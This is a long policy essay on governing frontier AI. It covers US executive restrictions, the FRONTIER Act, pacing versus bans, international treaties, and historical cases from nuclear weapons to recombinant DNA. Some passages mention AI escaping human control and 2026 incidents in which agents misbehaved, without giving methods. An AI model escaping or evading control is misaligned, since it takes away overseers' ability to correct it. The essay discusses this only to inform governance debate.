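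The American government has already blocked access to AI models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such regulation by the president as less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute.

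Congress cannot prevent abuse simply by declining to legislate. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a formal power to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. It would also take away some informal powers, because no one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model over that risk by any other route. The secretary would have to give reasons in writing and notify Congress within three days.

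This protection applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the restriction, so a president who cited espionage or another national security concern could argue that it did not apply. The commerce secretary would also appoint the official in charge of AI security and could overrule that official's advice, so a secretary who wanted to show favouritism would meet little resistance inside the department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that must run the scheme.

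### Too little or too much

Casar thinks pacing would leave the worst danger in place. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote on the night of Amodei's November essay, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice this in time, and wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound every country.

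Pacing and a permanent ban could be closer in practice than they sound. If an agency demanded safeguards that no company could provide, pacing would amount to a ban while that lasted. But officials could allow superintelligence once they judged the safeguards adequate, whereas ending a permanent ban would require Congress to pass another law. People who don't trust regulators to resist commercial pressure should prefer the ban, and those who think safety research will succeed have reason to prefer the agency.

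Sacks thinks even pacing would slow the United States too much, because China would not wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If two successive models were each delayed by 90 days, and each delay set progress back by the full 90 days, the United States would lose about six months, which could be its whole lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a company could keep doing research with its older models during the wait.

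Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he proposes blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and making it harder to copy American models. According to The Business Times, he supports three bills that include an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China. This could give the US more time for caution, but it gives China a reason to see American safety proposals as a way to hold it back.

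### Why one country's law may not be enough

American law can reach American companies and people who do business with them, but Congress cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in Beijing. Hot Air notes that Chinese companies published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If Congress made American companies safe while companies elsewhere kept racing, it would reduce the danger from the current leaders, but those other companies might take the lead.

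National law can still be useful, since most of the frontier companies are American and a country can hardly ask others to accept rules it has refused to adopt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but less so than about international regulation, where it finds the hardest questions. It also notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

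One international design is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever proposed a similar authority for AI projects above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Inspectors would probably start with chips and data centres, because large data centres are hard to hide. Inspection would get harder as developers learned to train strong models with less computing power. A finished model, unlike uranium, can also be copied in moments.

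Another design copies CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint project that would bring leading researchers together to work on AI safety, with shared computing power and access to advanced models. A more ambitious laboratory would build the frontier models itself while its members gave up their own projects. That would remove the reason for members to race one another, but it would also put enormous power in one institution, and members would have to trust that nobody was running a secret project.

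Andy Burnham's proposed pact starts from a principle, human control of AI, rather than from an institution. Almost any government could sign up to that principle. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on what counts as control, who may check for it, and what happens to a country that loses it.

China's first reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned that spreading fear and seeking confrontation would damage international efforts to govern AI. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Their complaint has some basis, because Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips. Yet China's own AI safety framework warns that AI is tending towards recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. Hot Air, which reports all of this, takes it as evidence that China will never cooperate.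 It could equally mean that Chinese officials agree with much of what Amodei says about the danger but reject the export controls.

The United Nations has so far created forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Neither covers military AI or has the power to inspect a company or stop a model. A shared account of the evidence could still help, since governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on limits.

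### Whether treaties work

Even a signed treaty might change little. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and statistically pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security.

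Only the treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended. In other fields, the only design feature that showed potential to improve a treaty's results was an enforcement mechanism. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing norms and expectations than through long legal processes.

This is discouraging for a pact on AI, which would most resemble the treaties on security and the environment. But the average includes successes, such as the famous agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A treaty's effect is also hard to measure. Treaties look more effective than they are if governments mainly sign what they already planned to do, and less effective if governments save them for the hardest problems. Few of the cases involve anything like frontier AI, where a handful of companies and two countries account for most of the activity.

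The findings about trade and enforcement suggest how to write an AI treaty. It could give its members access to advanced chips on condition that they admit inspectors, and cut off those that refuse. Countries would then have a reason to join and to comply. A bare declaration that humans must stay in control would offer neither trade benefits nor enforcement. The United States would have to offer China some of the chips that Amodei wants to withhold, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

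## How governments handled earlier dangers

People who argue about whether governments will manage AI usually turn to history, with optimists citing the ozone layer and pessimists the nuclear arms race. To get further, they need to decide what makes a past danger similar to AI before looking at how it turned out. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to study how policymakers had handled comparable dangers, and he and Luke Muehlhauser began by listing the similarities that mattered.

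### Six points of resemblance

According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a past case can tell us something about AGI if it largely shares these features:

1. The danger may become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience of it when that happens.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
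5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

A danger should be easier to handle when leaders have a personal incentive to deal with it. It is harder to handle when its timing is unpredictable, when governments have little experience with it, or when the response requires coordination. Governments therefore look worst when they mishandle a danger that threatened their own leaders.

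Climate change is a weak comparison on this test because it gives leaders much less personal reason to act than AI does. Sinick also thought its expected damage was far smaller than AI's, a judgment that depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Smallpox had been killing people for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it, and several countries had already eliminated it at home. Rich countries also stood to save money on routine vaccination, which cost the United States alone about $100 million in 1968.

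Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis more similar to AI risk, and took it as a small reason to worry about how policymakers would handle AGI. He thought the ozone case deserved more study because governments might have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly.

None of this research was deep. For the financial crisis, Sinick relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and for ozone he summarised the first 100 pages of another. MIRI published the findings early to get feedback and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The list of features is more useful than the findings. Historians have since learned much more about some of the cases.

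### Nuclear weapons

Leo Szilárd, a physicist who fled Germany when Hitler took power, is the usual example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted early. In 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, he secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one reaction set off more reactions.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the patent gets too much credit. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he explains that Szilárd's scheme needed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody yet knew existed, and that no experiment supported his guesses about it. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". British officials who showed little interest in 1934 had no good way to tell this warning from the many that come to nothing, so they were not being foolish.

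Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in late 1938. Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions for years, so he quickly saw the danger and asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but the voluntary agreement failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to join. He published a paper reporting that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilárd, this paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

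Szilárd had more success in reaching the president. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted Franklin Roosevelt by letter that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee to coordinate research. But the committee's work was modest, and Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built. A 1941 British report mattered more. It found that the United States could probably make a bomb without great difficulty. The committee's chairman did not pass the report on, so a British visitor had to persuade other officials in person. Szilárd is also an odd model for people who want governments to restrain AI, because he then wanted the Allies to develop the bomb first.

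#### The attempt at international control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to prevent a nuclear arms race. He took the idea to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, a year before the bombing of Hiroshima. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers to the American government, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years.

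The government took these warnings seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a plan drawn up in March 1946 by a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

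Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to abolish the great powers' veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

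Ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to the blog post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

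Governments discussed international control of nuclear weapons early, while only the United States had the bomb, and for a time official US policy was to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the effort failed for many reasons, any one of which might have been enough. By the middle of 1946, the US and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A treaty on AI could run into the same argument about who must reveal or give up something first.

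#### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers wrote most of the early histories and described his response as a triumph of crisis management. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces how historians have moved away from that account and now tend to describe a dangerous draw that both sides reached through misjudgment, last-minute compromise and good luck.

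Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had bad information. A senior commander had told him that the island's palm trees would hide them. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*, which draws on newly released Soviet documents, describes how officers then flew over the sites and found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart. They told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. American intelligence also lacked important information. It never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

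The most famous close call came on 27 October, when American ships and planes surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2022), former Soviet officers recall that its captain thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed the captain down, and the order never reached the torpedo crew.

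How close this came to war is disputed. The men who described the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo in his only known public account. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, finds many contradictions among nine published accounts and argues that the peaceful ending was not luck. The American Scholar places his earlier book and Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* at opposite ends of the debate about the whole crisis.

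Even if Voorhees is right about the submarine, both leaders made decisions without facts they badly needed. They still showed restraint. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Sinick thought that even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war would count against the leaders, because they had every personal reason to avoid such a war.

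#### The non-proliferation treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. When the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, 24 years after Bohr's warnings, five countries had tested a bomb. At the start of 2026 nine countries had a total of about 12,187 nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*.

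Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out in the treaty's favour that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has managed to build a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

But countries that wanted a bomb had good reason not to join the treaty. India refused, and so Pakistan stayed out too, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records. Both later built nuclear weapons, which suggests that membership partly reflected what countries already intended. West Germany and Australia are better evidence that the treaty had an effect. Both hesitated because they feared giving up an option they might need, but they joined, and neither has built a bomb. Statistical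 research has not settled the question, and the 13 studies compared in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reach different results.

The nuclear nonproliferation treaty is also under strain. In May 2026 a conference to review it ended without agreement for the third time in a row, as the United States and Iran argued over Iran's nuclear programme (AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026)). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February, and negotiators deleted the draft's direct call for talks on a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

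### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Progress then slowed. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that required research and cooperation but no cuts in CFC use. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs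 by the end of the century.

They agreed to this before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic hole. They also made the treaty easy to tighten, and within five years they had turned the cuts into an almost complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. Poorer countries got more time and a fund, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

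Companies released a great deal of CFCs in the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty. In a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also kept working despite cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

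The phase-out of CFCs is probably the best example of governments managing a global danger from technology, but it had some advantages that AI lacks. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Customers did not much care which gas cooled their refrigerators. An AI company has no equally capable substitute to sell that is known to be safe. Regulators could also identify CFCs by their chemical formulas and measure them in the air, but nobody can measure the danger of a frontier model in this way.

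### The 2008 financial crisis

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small American regulator, in the late 1990s. She was worried about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages. Banks were trading huge quantities of them privately, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. In May 1998 she published a paper on whether these contracts needed new rules.

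In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more regulation. The treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. Lawrence Summers, then the deputy treasury secretary, also opposed her. That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily and held enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed. Federal Reserve officials feared for the wider financial system and arranged for a group of banks to rescue the fund.

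This was an early warning of the kind of failure Born had feared. Congress responded by temporarily stopping her commission from writing new rules. In 2000, after she had left, it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Eight years later, the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had used derivatives to insure mortgage investments and could not pay when those investments failed.

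Born identified an important weakness ten years before the crisis, and powerful officials dismissed her. She did not foresee the whole crisis, though. Blinder lists seven main causes, including a housing bubble, heavy borrowing, bad mortgage lending and far too generous credit ratings. Stricter rules on derivatives would have addressed only some of these.

According to MIRI, Sinick found this worrying because most businesses and workers lose from a recession, including many people in power, and yet they failed to prevent this one. Senior officials seemed overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters. Some risks fell under no agency's authority, which is another case of the problem of many hands. Sinick expected the same problem with AI if people thought the risk was small, because each would think they probably wouldn't be the one to suffer.

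Sinick treated the crisis mainly as a failure of national coordination. Adam Tooze's history *Crashed* (2018) puts much more weight on European banks, which had borrowed heavily in dollars and bought many American mortgage investments. Preventing the crisis would therefore have needed more cooperation between countries than Sinick assumed.

Officials did much better once the crisis had begun. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue within three weeks of the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks. In 2010 Congress passed a law that brought most derivatives under regulation, 12 years after Born raised the question. Governments could not repair a loss of control over AI the way they could repair a damaged financial system.

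### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers began to wonder whether another was on its way, and by the early 1990s Congress was asking NASA how to find out. In July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. This was an unusually good warning, because anyone with a telescope could see the damage and nobody was hurt.

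In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the remaining risk from the largest asteroids is much smaller than it once seemed.

Governments have been slower to find smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide, any of which could devastate a region, by 2020. By the deadline NASA had found less than half of them. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide that nobody had detected exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. But in September 2022 NASA showed for the first time that people could change an asteroid's path, by crashing a spacecraft into a small one and shortening its orbit around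 a larger one by about half an hour.

Most of the work on asteroids needed only modest funding and one capable agency. No company profits from asteroids, so nobody lobbied against the search, and no country had to trust a rival. Astronomers could estimate how many asteroids remained to be found. Governments still missed a deadline that would have cost little to meet, probably because voters were unlikely to notice.

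### COVID-19

Warnings about a pandemic were common before 2020. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, issued one in September 2019. On 30 December a doctor in Wuhan, Li Wenliang, told colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS, and the police reprimanded him. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Many Western governments let most of February pass without preparing for a large outbreak at home.

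Scientists responded quickly to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States approved a vaccine for emergency use that December. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. WHO members adopted an agreement on future pandemics in May 2025, but left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses to later talks.

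The pandemic also tested whether anyone can tell in advance which governments will cope. In October 2019 experts published the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries' readiness for an outbreak from 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th with 54. By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded about 2,500 COVID deaths per million people and New Zealand about 10.

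New Zealand is a remote island country, so it is not a fair comparison by itself. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) looked at 177 countries and found no meaningful link between pandemic preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that higher-scoring countries did have fewer deaths, once the researchers adjusted for those countries' older populations and for undercounted deaths in some countries.

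The Index probably had some value, but it was a poor guide to how the United States would do. It measured things like laboratories and emergency plans, but could not measure whether leaders would use them well or people would cooperate. An index of governments' readiness for AI could have the same problem if it counted testing agencies and laws.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives each case a rough score on the six features, from 0 (little resemblance to AGI) to 2 (strong resemblance).

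| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Ozone | 2008 crisis | Asteroids | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Little experience | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard global coordination | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful work in advance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaders' personal incentives | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Global stakes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **12** | **8** | **7** | **8** | **11** |

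Nuclear weapons and COVID-19 score highest, and governments handled neither as well as they handled ozone or asteroids, which is mildly discouraging. Coordination was also easier in the two successes. But many of the scores could easily be a point higher or lower. For example, the 1 for the financial crisis is a guess, because Sinick could not tell how much advance work it would have taken to prevent it.

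The features also leave out important differences. Nuclear weapons have all the features, yet Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways they are a poor analogy for AI. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies are developing most AI. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but the danger of an AI accident is harder to picture. Bomb tests are also easier to detect from outside a country than AI development is. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

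### People who acted decades ahead

Most of the officials in these cases were responding to events that had already happened. Preparing for advanced AI might require officials to act many years before the danger arrives, so researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for people who had successfully acted that far ahead.

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 possible cases of people trying to deal with a problem at least a decade ahead, and scored each case out of 10. Cases scored higher if people had acted many years in advance against a severe and unfamiliar threat, with little support from other scientists and little feedback on whether their efforts were working.

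None of the cases was clearly as prescient as Szilárd, who scored 7.24. The effort against antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11. It began with Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. The average score was 5.6. Several other cases, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline, were reactions to problems that already existed.

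The scores are very uncertain, and over half the cases might have scored as high as Szilárd's on a closer look. Szilárd's own score may be too high if Wellerstein is right about the patent. So the survey suggests that clear examples of people preparing well for distant dangers are hard to find, but it does not show that there are none.

The earlier cases differed from AI most in how much feedback people got. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss planned their mountain defences by watching other countries' wars. Korzekwa suggests that feedback may be common, in which case people working on AI should expect some too, or that AI may be a rare exception. The incidents of 2026 support the first possibility for ordinary failures, because companies could study what their agents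 had done, but this would not help with a system that escaped control permanently the first time it failed.

### When a shock leads to the wrong action

A warning shot can also lead governments to take major action on the wrong problem. Buck (2025), in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, while admitting to not being an expert on it. George W. Bush had campaigned for a humble foreign policy. One faction in his party had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government since the late 1990s, but before the attacks of 11 September 2001 it was only one of several groups competing for influence.

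Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. But the attacks made people afraid of much worse terrorism, perhaps with biological or chemical weapons, and the faction already had a plan that seemed to fit the mood. The public did not call for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. American forces found no active weapons programmes, and the occupation went badly, partly because the Americans dismissed most of the Iraqi army and government.

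Buck thinks an AI disaster could have a similar effect. If criminals used AI to kill thousands of people, for example, officials who were mainly worried about AI escaping control might gain influence and push through rules they had wanted for years. Those rules might be wise, but officials could also choose them badly or carry them out incompetently. Buck therefore wants people to work out good plans before a disaster happens. Even if leaders act once they see the danger, what they do may depend on whose plan is ready.

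Shocks do not always have such large effects. Buck notes that COVID-19 did not lead to a comparable effort against even worse pandemics, though it killed thousands of times as many people as the September 11 attacks. People may react differently to disease than to an enemy. An AI disaster might involve an enemy, an accident or both, so it is hard to say which reaction it would provoke.

### Why comparisons with the past mislead

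Five cases are too few to support a forecast. If ozone and asteroids count as successes and the other three as failures, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if the cases were a random sample. They aren't a random sample, because people choose famous cases, which tend to be disasters or celebrated rescues. People also already know how each case ended when they judge how much it resembles AI.

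Successful prevention is especially easy to miss. If Congress had listened to Born in 1998 and the financial crisis had been milder, few people would know her name, and bankers might consider her rules unnecessary. A list of famous dangers therefore probably makes governments look worse than they are. Nuclear war would bias the record the other way, because if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in one, few historians might have survived to record the failure.

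Luck can also look like skill. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and wants scholars to take luck more seriously. A small calculation shows how little a happy ending proves. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that Kennedy and Khrushchev had the crisis well under control, with a 1% chance of nuclear war, or that they were gambling, with a 30% chance. These numbers are only illustrations. Once the historian learns that there was no war, the probability that the leaders were in control becomes

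(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.59.

The peaceful ending raises the historian's confidence in the leaders only from 50% to 59%, because things would usually have ended peacefully even under reckless leaders.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. To learn more from it, they pay less attention to the outcome than to how people formed beliefs and made decisions. In two of the nuclear episodes, this approach reveals the same problem: the people making the decision lacked an important fact that someone else in the government knew. In 1941 an American official did not pass on a report that the bomb was feasible, and in 1962 Soviet officers knew that palm trees would not hide the missiles but could not get the news to Khrushchev.

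## When the public and the government reacted differently to a new technology

Public alarm can make officials deal with a danger they have neglected, or adopt rules that the danger does not justify. Sometimes neither the public nor the government takes much notice, even while people are dying. The histories of recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and cars include examples of all three.

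### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment that included putting some genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research.

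By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Scientists who heard about it at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, which Berg chaired, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that some scientists thought this unnecessary, but all of them complied.

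About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had little evidence about the risks. On the third evening, lawyers told them that they could be sued for accidents and that the secretary of labor might write their rules. This made them more determined to agree. The next day they voted to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules a day later.

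The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and called for weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. At first they applied only to researchers funded by the NIH. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies soon required the same of the scientists they funded, and that most companies complied voluntarily.

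#### The public joins in

The scientists hoped that Asilomar would calm people. Instead, newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject began to print frightening headlines, as Time's *Doomsday* described. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that many people connected the research with older talk of redesigning human beings, though the researchers were working with microbes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private.

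In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most crowded cities. That July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required, and the city wrote the board's advice into law. The law banned P4 work in Cambridge and made the NIH guidelines compulsory there.

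Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to cities. Fredrickson favoured guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than Congress could amend a law.

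NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. In 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80% of studies. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

The stricter local law did not drive companies away from Cambridge. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, chose the city in 1980 because it was near Harvard and MIT and the political fight there was over. Neighbouring cities had no rules, so the firm could not tell what rules they might adopt. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in Somerville after residents objected and the city considered a ban. By 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists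 credit the hearings with making Cambridge a global centre for biotechnology. The hearings probably deserve less credit than that, since the universities were already there.

### Whether Asilomar supports self-regulation

Asilomar is good evidence that experts can restrain themselves. The scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, and they gave up experiments they badly wanted to do. Companies apparently always followed the guidelines too, although no federal law required them to. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) attributes this to social pressure.

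But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The field was small enough for Berg to choose the guest list himself, and most of the scientists depended on public money. Scientists proposed the rules, but a government agency could enforce them by withholding grants, so for most researchers this was closer to a binding rule than to self-regulation. Frontier AI also has a small number of developers, but no agency funds their work. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg noted that the researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions, while many scientists by then worked for private companies.

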